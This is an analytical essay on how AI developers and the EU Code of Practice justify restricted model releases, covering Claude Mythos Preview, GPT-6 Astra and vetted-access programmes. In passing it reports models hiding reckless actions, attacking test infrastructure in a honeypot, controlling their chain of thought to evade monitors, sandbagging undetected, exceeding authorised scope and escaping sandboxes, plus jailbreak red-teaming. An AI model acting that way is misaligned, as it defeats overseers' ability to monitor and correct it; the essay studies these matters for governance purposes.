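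These conditions constrain a restricted release less than they appear to. If a rival published a dangerous cyber model with almost no filters while OpenAI offered a similar one only to vetted researchers, OpenAI could open its model to all paying customers with modest filters and still be more protective than the rival. The remaining check would be OpenAI's own assessment that overall risk would barely rise, and Williams and colleagues' doubts about such comparisons apply to that assessment.

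Rivals' deployments can also affect the decision without this clause. As part of its ordinary review, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require the public acknowledgement at that step. A rival's release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had adjusted them.

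In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, was fairly positive about the clause. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival, but thought a promise to publish the comparison was better than nothing. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3 of the policy went further by weakening Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause when safeguards fell short. A pause now depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. DeepMind likewise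 warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta built a comparison with existing tools into its threshold by asking whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If existing tools already made the same outcome possible, the model might never count as critical, and Meta would have no rule to relax. OpenAI makes a similar comparison when it chooses which risks to track, since the harm must be "net new" compared with the tools of 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, new models from rivals don't change it.

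These clauses all address the worry that a careful company will lose customers to a careless one without making the public safer. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits for the industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause in training and testing as a reason for shared standards. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If rivals accepted such limits, OpenAI and Anthropic would have less reason to use their escape clauses. The proposal binds nobody yet, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in limits that also bind its competitors.

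### How much assurance is enough

Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes OpenAI for never stating how sure it must be that its safeguards work. He argues that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous model, so the phrase does little to distinguish High from other levels. He finds the same vagueness in the biological threshold, which could mean enabling a tiny fraction of novices or nearly all of them. The difference matters for vetted access, where a company could treat one bad user in a thousand as an excellent record or a disaster, depending on what one user can do.

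OpenAI holds that judgement must fit the case. Its list of safeguards is illustrative, and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". There is a good argument for this, since a fixed number of red-team hours would suit a public chatbot better than a programme for twelve laboratories, and attackers would soon make any published technical standard out of date. When it launched version 2 of its framework, OpenAI also said it had introduced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice.

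The argument is a better reason for flexible measures than for leaving the pass mark unstated. Under version 2, OpenAI's staff must identify, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and "an efficacy threshold". So OpenAI expects to set numbers or other targets for individual deployments. It could publish them with the release decision, or at least give them to an outside reviewer before testing begins, without holding every model to the same standard.

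xAI was more concrete in its August 2025 framework. It set a target of answering fewer than one in twenty restricted queries as a condition of deployment. Outsiders can at least check a number like that, although it measures how often the model refuses and tells them little about who has access. A developer could meet the target and still give an unfiltered version to a careless partner.

Since September 2026 OpenAI has described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", while warning that each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This is a fair warning about precision, but a weaker reason for choosing the acceptable level of risk only after seeing the results, especially when the people choosing also want to release the model.

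| Framework | What limited access does | Who decides | If a rival releases a similar model | Closest ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Internal use avoids misuse safeguards in biology and chemistry; trust in vetted users can support outside access | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | Safeguards may fall, with public notice, if they stay stronger than the rival's | Exemption for staff, risk reduction for outsiders |
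| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Can reduce misuse, but safeguards apply during development too | As for High | As for High | Risk reduction, with a halt until OpenAI specifies a standard |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Lets vetted users have fewer filters if other controls give equivalent assurance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards may fall, with a public acknowledgement of the danger | Risk reduction |
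| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Contributes to an argument about overall risk | Anthropic's leadership | A pause depends partly on Anthropic's lead | Risk reduction |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Can postpone the review required before general availability | A corporate governance body | Adoption of the measures may depend on other developers | Exemption |
| Meta (2025, since replaced) | Confines a high-risk model until mitigations work | Senior leadership | Existing tools may keep a model below the critical threshold | Fallback |

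## How two restricted models were justified in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a model because of what it could do to other people's computer systems. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group. Because Anthropic decided outside its safety framework, while OpenAI had to satisfy the Critical threshold in its own, the two companies had to prove different things.

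### Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after its staff had used an early version for six weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision not to make the model generally available largely to its cybersecurity skills. With little human steering, Mythos Preview could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases could write working code to exploit them.

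One of Anthropic's tests used Firefox 147, in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes and asked it, in 250 trials, to turn them into code that could copy a secret file. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most exploitable bugs and used four of them to run its own code. Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably. Anthropic ran the trials without the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so a success would not have been enough to break into a real user's machine.

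Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, it assessed four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, harm from a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions), and dramatic acceleration of research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and it expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It covered cyber capabilities in a separate part of the card.

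The footnote could be read as showing that the policy failed when it was needed, because a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell had passed every test in it. A more charitable reading is that the policy deals with a different scale of harm. It reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a wave of hacking could be very damaging without being that severe. But Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for regulators, with much lower thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could plausibly reach those. It is unclear from the footnote whether this second framework would have required any limit.

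The charitable reading explains the decision better, but it also implies that Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily and could lift the restriction by its own choice. No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to show that releasing the model's cyber skills more widely would be safe.

### Fifty partners and no blocking

Anthropic called its programme for the model Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The partners could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, on their own systems and on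 open-source code. Fortune (2026) reported that they would share what they learned with the wider industry.

Anthropic relied on two protections against cyber misuse: vetting the partners, and monitoring them with probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The probes were meant to detect three kinds of use: prohibited use, such as writing computer worms; high-risk work with some legitimate purposes, such as developing exploits; and ordinary security work that could be abused, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not block exchanges when a probe fired. It cited the "very limited and targeted nature of this release", since blocking would have stopped defenders from doing the work they had the model for.

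Anthropic kept classifiers on Mythos Preview that blocked dangerous chemical and biological content in real time, and it controlled who could get an exemption. It therefore accepted trust in a partner in place of blocking for cybersecurity, where partners needed the dangerous functions, but not for biology, where they had no such need.

This arrangement is closest to the fallback ground, in which a developer limits access until its other safeguards are good enough, although Anthropic imposed the limit on itself. Restriction also served to reduce risk inside the programme, where it justified leaving the blocks off. This relies heavily on vetting, and the launch-day leak to a private Discord group showed that people who were not on the list of partners could use the model.

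Vetting customers also did little to prevent harm the model might cause on its own. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by almost every measure, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. On rare occasions, early versions had taken reckless steps to finish a task and appeared to hide them. Anthropic was itself using the model heavily for coding and other autonomous work, so limiting the number of customers left much of this risk in place.

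### What testers and commentators made of it

Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview to outside testers, who ran it on private cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with the kinds of weakness that real ones have. It was the first model to complete one of these ranges, and it also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly secured company networks on its own.

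The testers also found limits. The ranges often lacked the defensive tools that real networks have, and the model failed on another range that simulated industrial control equipment. It found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. These results are a lower bound on the model's ability, since it was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on generated text. Even so, they support a narrower worry than "too dangerous to release" suggests. Attackers with the model would seriously threaten poorly defended organisations, but the tests give less reason to think that it could defeat strong defences unaided.

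The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, defended Anthropic's decision to restrict access, arguing that open access would have given attackers exploits for nearly all important software. He contrasted this with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, which rested on uncertainty about what the model might do. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, said the launch departed from how companies had released their leading models. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted a warning in a leaked Anthropic draft that coming models would find and exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

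Anthropic's own case was that defenders should have these abilities first, because it expected similar ones to spread soon, perhaps to developers less concerned with safety. If that is right, a restriction is useful only while defenders keep that lead, and what partners do in that time matters as much as which partners have access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. This is good evidence that defenders used their head start, but it does not show how many of the flaws they had repaired.

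When Anthropic releases a model much more capable than those in its last Risk Report, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* makes the narrower criticism that Anthropic missed the policy's deadline. It cites the system card as an admission that Anthropic had publicly deployed the model by 7 April. The argument depends on when a launch to partners begins to count as deployment, which a policy written with public launches in mind can easily leave unclear.

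### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic tied wider release to better safeguards. In April it wrote that it planned to block prohibited uses of generally available models with strong cyber skills, and in many or most cases to block high-risk work such as exploit development too. It did not promise to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but intended to apply what it learned from the preview to later models and their filters.

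On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, its restricted programme, which already had about 50 partners. Each new organisation had to meet the programme's entry requirements. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the restricted group.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits*, Fable 5 passes some prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. The sensitive areas include cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's behaviour to train a rival. Mythos 5's safeguards are "lifted in some areas", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Glasswing,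 in collaboration with the US government, and planned a broader trusted access programme later.

Under this arrangement, a customer's status determines which requests the model will answer. The public can now use the model but not all of its functions, and filters restrict access as the partner list did in April. Anyone who found a reliable way around Fable 5's filters would have much of what Mythos 5 offers without being vetted. The public release therefore depends on how well the filters resist attack, and the risk-reduction ground for Mythos 5 depends on trust in its users.

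Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from treating no existing safeguards as sufficient to releasing a public version in under three months. Anthropic had said that new filters would come first, and they did. But it had set no public standard for how good the filters must be, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met a fixed standard or Anthropic had become more comfortable with the risk.

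Anthropic did report one figure for the safeguards, which it had deliberately tuned to be cautious. They triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure measures how often the filters interrupt people, including those with harmless requests, but not how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic also covered both models in one system card, where it applied some results for Mythos 5 "by extension" to Fable 5. That is reasonable for behaviour that comes from the shared model, but it would not be enough for misuse, because the difference between the two products is in their filters.

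### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's justification started from a written threshold for Critical cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and on 1 September it designated the model Critical.

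Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, recalled a different published one, and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tests from vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and exploited two unreported flaws.

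OpenAI also had its experts run Astra against a hardened, widely used browser and a hardened operating system kernel. The experts could supervise for safety and check results but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a build of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded against the official release 12 hours later. Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

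Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

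This fits poorly with a threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's evidence covers only two targets in its own laboratory, and Irregular's results on the hardest targets conflict with it. The two sets of tests may have used different definitions of "hardened", or OpenAI's set-up, with up to 64 helper agents working for hours, may have got better performance from the model. OpenAI resolved the doubt by choosing the stricter category. That was the careful choice, but the designation was a judgement about mixed evidence and could have been different.

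### How OpenAI argued that its safeguards were enough

OpenAI could not rely on the exemption ground for Astra because the framework requires safeguards at the Critical level during development too. It had to argue instead that it had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it identified two ways such harm could occur. A malicious user could get Astra to attack critical systems, or Astra could take harmful action without authorisation.

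To defend against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers that monitor conversations and the model's internal activity, and restricted or banned suspicious accounts. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, although half came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in training. Astra's figure is for the model alone, without the classifiers.

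Four private companies then tried to get past the full set of defences, with more information about why each attack failed than an ordinary customer would have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI patched them. Its internal testers had an easier job because they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, so their findings are less worrying than they sound. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent.

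OpenAI relied mainly on training to prevent unauthorised action, with monitoring as a second layer. It built a honeypot test that gave a model a very hard hacking task and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Its monitor for customers' use of Astra runs alongside the model and can pause a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or react after the harm is done.

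The monitor partly depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra has become better at controlling what it writes there. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much longer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring. It did not test whether Astra actually does so, and it did not have enough time to finish testing the model as an agent.

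When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose and hide it, a monitor reading the model's chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases in one dataset, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. But its *Safety overview* (2026) says that these results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade detection, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

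OpenAI has less assurance than before that it would notice a model scoring low on purpose. This hardly matters for the cyber designation, because OpenAI already treats that threshold as crossed. It matters more for the findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in improving AI systems, because those rest on tests in which the model scored too low to reach those thresholds.

### What the access limit did for Astra

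OpenAI staff compiled these arguments in an internal Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on that report. OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Restricted access played a limited part in that reasoning. The public version depended on refusals, classifiers and account enforcement, and the access programme determined how far OpenAI would relax these safeguards for people it trusted.

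Organisations can apply to that programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak, for their teams, and individuals can join by verifying their identity. Each member must turn on extra account security to use the programme's more permissive setting, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI is also taking steps to keep out high-risk organisations and countries. At launch, it offered advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers and planned to open Daybreak Blue afterwards.

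Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit under its ordinary safeguards, and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. In a separate test of advanced cyber tasks, it completed only 3.5 per cent of requests even with Daybreak Blue. Approved users could therefore do much more with the model than the public could, but still faced firm limits, whereas Anthropic had blocked nothing in cybersecurity for its partners in April.

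This makes OpenAI's argument for Astra stronger in one respect. A thief who took over a Daybreak account would still have to get past classifiers to obtain the most dangerous help, and OpenAI had listed compromised accounts and use outside an approved purpose among the threats it planned for. The safeguards also make Astra less useful to defenders. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and meant to widen access as it made them more precise. In that sense the limit on advanced functions was also a fallback, while the case for the public model rested on risk reduction.

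OpenAI expanded what Astra could do as well as who could use it. On 29 September it added an appendix to the system card for dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, an important new feature is one of the changes that can make an existing Safeguards Report out of date, so a launch like this is a more direct test of the rule than an increase in users.

Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis for the consultancy Futurum, described the launch as a "phased, trust-gated rollout" and noted the decline in monitorability. Vetting users helps against hackers, but it doesn't address the risk that a model whose reasoning is harder to read could cause trouble for an honest customer.

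### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first restricted who could use it, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). The restriction alone does not show Google's reason for it, because that depends on whether Google's review rule covers every external launch or only general availability.

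Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Vetting customers would have been a poor remedy because the problem was the model's own behaviour. Cancelling the release protects customers, but OpenAI's rules for internal use determine what the model may do on the company's own systems.

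## Restricted access in the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, so their limits on Mythos and Astra must also comply with its Safety and Security chapter. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues treat restriction both as a safeguard that can help make a model's risk acceptable and as a step that a signatory must consider when the risk is not acceptable. The European Commission, which publishes the official text, and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. But under the chapter's stated objectives, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its duties under the AI Act.

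### How a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory sets tiers for each systemic risk, which serve as capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. Signatories must define them by capability but may add other measures, such as risk estimates, so published summaries of the Code differ on what the tiers measure. Signatories must always set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it.

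A signatory must describe the safeguards each tier requires and justify how it uses the tiers to conclude that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Reaching a tier therefore does not by itself determine whether the signatory may go ahead. Vetted access can count toward acceptability by reducing risk, even though the model stays in the same capability tier. A signatory could also make vetted access a required safeguard by stating in its framework that models in a certain tier go only to vetted users.

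Access also affects the estimate of risk before the signatory adds any safeguards. The chapter's appendices list the release strategy, the number of users, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model as sources of risk. A signatory with few users can therefore start from a lower estimate, but it should not count the same restriction again as a safeguard. The appendices also cover risks for which a few people can do disproportionate harm. Limiting the number of users reduces those risks only if it excludes those people.

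The safety margin must cover circumvention, so a developer that relies on vetted access has to allow for stolen logins, false identities and approved staff who share their access. A developer that assumes nobody will get around its access controls has left no margin for circumvention, however cautiously it tested the model's capabilities.

### Vetted access as a safeguard

Measure 5.1 requires signatories to implement appropriate safety mitigations and gives eight examples. One is staging access, which can mean limiting API access (a connection to a model on the developer's own servers) to vetted users, expanding access gradually in light of monitoring, or not publishing the weights at first. A signatory doesn't have to use any of the eight, but its mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and take account of how the signatory releases and distributes the model.

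The release strategy changes which attacks matter. A developer that has switched off a partner's filters gains little from testing whether the partner can get around them, and should instead test whether an outsider can gain access to the partner's account. If the developer plans to publish the weights, its safeguards have to withstand users retraining the model. The chapter gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, which target the model, only as examples of adversarial pressure, and the obvious equivalent for a vetted programme is an attempt to get through the vetting.

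Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards more broadly and deeply the more the decision to accept the risk depends on them. They must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Vetting that merely backs up strong filters may need only light testing. Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos Preview did not block cyber requests, so it depended much more on vetting, which would need more thorough testing.

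Under Appendix 3.3, a developer whose case rests on trust in its users should also try to defeat its own vetting, for instance by paying testers to apply under false identities. This is more demanding than what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests for trust-based access. The appendix concerns "model evaluations", but the chapter defines a model evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk, and signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating that risk. A signatory would therefore have a weak case for excluding vetting on the ground that an identity check is not part of a model.

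Developers must also test capabilities rigorously when access is limited. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the expected use of the model and the skill of the people likely to misuse it. If one of the developer's scenarios involves a criminal group taking over a partner's account, the testers need to work as hard as that group would to draw out the model's capabilities, even if every partner is honest.

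### Restriction when the risk is not acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If they have not, or can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the risk again before proceeding. They must also, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict its availability through licences or usage limits, withdraw it or recall it.

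This is the stricter form of the fallback ground, since the narrower release is allowed only if its own risk is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also interprets the rule as requiring safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before any progression. A developer therefore can't justify a release to partners merely by pointing out that a public release would be riskier.

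The measure is less clear about models that customers already use. It sets no deadline for narrowing access, and the phrase "as necessary" lets the signatory choose between changing the licence and recalling the model.

### A model that is acceptable only for fifty partners

If a developer finds that its model is too dangerous to release to the public but acceptable to release to fifty named companies, the chapter permits the limited release, because restricting who gets the model is part of what makes the risk acceptable. The hard part is showing that access will stay limited to those companies.

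In an example with invented numbers, the developer accepts up to 1 unit of expected harm a year from cyber misuse. A public release would cause 8 units, while release to the fifty partners would cause 0.3 if no outsiders gained access. The developer estimates a one-half chance that outsiders will gain access during the year, and each month they go undetected adds 0.4 units. If the developer would take one month to detect them, the expected harm from the partner release is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 units, which is within the limit. If detection would take six months, the expected harm is 0.3 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.5 units, which exceeds it.

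Restricting access to the same fifty partners can pass or fail depending on how quickly the developer notices a leak, so under Appendix 3.3 the developer ought to test its detection as well as its vetting. Signatories may give their estimates in words such as "moderate" instead of figures, which makes this kind of dependence easier to miss.

Mythos Preview comes close to this case in practice. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic's release to selected partners appears to be exactly the kind of staged, vetted access that the guidance on systemic risk suggests. That is right about the type of safeguard, but choosing one from the list of examples doesn't establish that the remaining risk was acceptable. The safety margin also has to cover failures like the launch-day leak.

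A developer that also offers a filtered version to the public cannot assess that version alone. The chapter's definition of a model generally covers all versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. For Anthropic, this would mean assessing Fable 5 together with Mythos 5.

In June 2026, Anthropic expanded restricted access from roughly fifty partners to roughly two hundred. Under the Code, wider access can trigger lighter tests, and a full reassessment is due when a change in the model's use materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. No number of new partners automatically triggers a full reassessment. However, signatories must state in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail, and a careful developer would include the size of its partner list.

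### A model that is too risky for its own developer

Measure 4.2 covers the development and use of a model as well as its placing on the market, and the chapter's glossary defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". If a developer's agents keep breaking out of their sandboxes, and it concludes that the risk is unacceptable even if only its staff use the model, keeping the model off the market would not satisfy the measure. The Code therefore has no general exemption for internal use like the one OpenAI's framework gives models with High biological capability.

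The developer has to change the model or the conditions in which it runs. It could remove tools, retrain the model or isolate it better, and then assess the risk again. The chapter's security measures also restrict access inside the company. Signatories limit how many people have direct access to unreleased weights, review those permissions at least every six months, and use sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out.

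The better interpretation of a ban on development and use is that the developer may still retrain the model to make it safer and run it to check whether the retraining worked. A literal reading would forbid both, but Measure 4.2 places new safeguards and reassessment "prior to proceeding". It is still hard to separate this work from prohibited development, since one training run can make a model both safer and more capable. A developer relying on this interpretation should be able to explain why each run is needed to reduce the risk.

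The "and/or" in the measure leaves room for separate decisions about internal use and release. A signatory could keep working on a model in-house if it found the risk of internal use acceptable but the risk of release unacceptable. It would have to assess the two risks separately, since internal use can be riskier than release.

The timing rules are weaker for models that never leave the company. Signatories must complete the full assessment before placing a model on the market, and again if something later undermines their justification. Before the model reaches the market, they must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, and widen the assessment if the results warrant it. A developer could set a trigger before staff first use the model, but the chapter doesn't require it to. Whether the Act covers a model that the developer never sells is a separate legal question.

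### How signatories have applied the chapter

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. The document's rule on release strategy follows Measure 5.1 but leaves out the example of vetted users. The Preparedness Framework, not the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how OpenAI takes trust in customers into account.

OpenAI's summary is also narrower than Measure 4.2. Its risk process applies to models deployed externally and, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight, "in some cases internally". A staff member who used an internal model to plan a biological attack would seem to fall outside this process. OpenAI does write that a model may be approved for continued development and internal use where the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies the Code's wider rule, but its explicit prohibition covers only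 deployment.

The document has two other gaps. OpenAI promises appropriate safety margins, but its only example concerns uncertainty about capability, and it gives no margin for people who get around access controls. The Code also requires tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI sets none and considers that risk a subject for monitoring after release. OpenAI may have filled these gaps in the full framework, since signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy and may remove sensitive details from the public one.

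Anthropic described the Code's mandatory frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The two are similar, but the policy did not require any limit on Mythos Preview, while the Code makes cyber offence one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Developers without an established policy can start from a sample framework that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based mainly on the chapter. METR warns that the sample may not fully meet the Code.

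### The Commission and restricted models

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier addressed Mythos before enforcement began. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) quotes him in April as saying that the Code obliges Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". In May, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), he said the issue was not who had access, and that Anthropic had to give the Commission assurances and reduce the potential risks. On this view, a signatory that restricts a model still has duties under the Code. However, Regnier was answering reporters, not giving a formal interpretation of the Code.

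One set of the AI Office's first information requests, in August, covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer would need evidence on some of the same subjects to defend a restricted release. In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her remark fits the broad wording of Measure 4.2, but it doesn't settle how much testing a release to vetted partners needs. The AI Office could pursue the question through the Signatory Taskforce, a group it chairs to keep signatories' application of the Code consistent.

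Restriction can also keep regulators from getting access to the model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Regnier had promised the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once enforcement started. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that in September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Independent evaluators must get access to models on the market, but signatories set the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

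The Commission is building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), because it does not want to depend on what providers tell it. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient.

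## Internal use under developers' frameworks

A developer that signs the EU Code must find a model's risk acceptable even if only its own staff will use it. Companies' own frameworks cover internal use less consistently. An internal model has no customers to misuse it, so developers can skip some safeguards, but four dangers arise inside the company. The model could automate AI research and speed it up beyond what people can supervise. It could act against its developer's wishes. A thief or spy could steal its weights. A model that is good at hacking could also attack other systems during its own training or testing. A developer can't satisfy a threshold for any of these dangers just by keeping the model in-house, and also needs evidence about its security, its monitoring and the model's behaviour.

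### Who counts as inside the company

Developers use the term "internal deployment" differently. In Meta's 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it covers "models that are exclusively available to Meta personnel" (quoted in Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). OpenAI left the term undefined in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, but in November 2026 used it for employees doing practical work with a model.

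Meta defines internal deployment by who has access to a model, while OpenAI defines it by how staff use the model. If researchers are testing a half-trained model in a sandbox, Meta's definition, read literally, already covers it because nobody outside the company can use it. Under OpenAI's definition, the model is still in research, and internal deployment starts when staff put it to practical use. A rule that OpenAI attaches to internal deployment may therefore not apply to a model that is still being tested.

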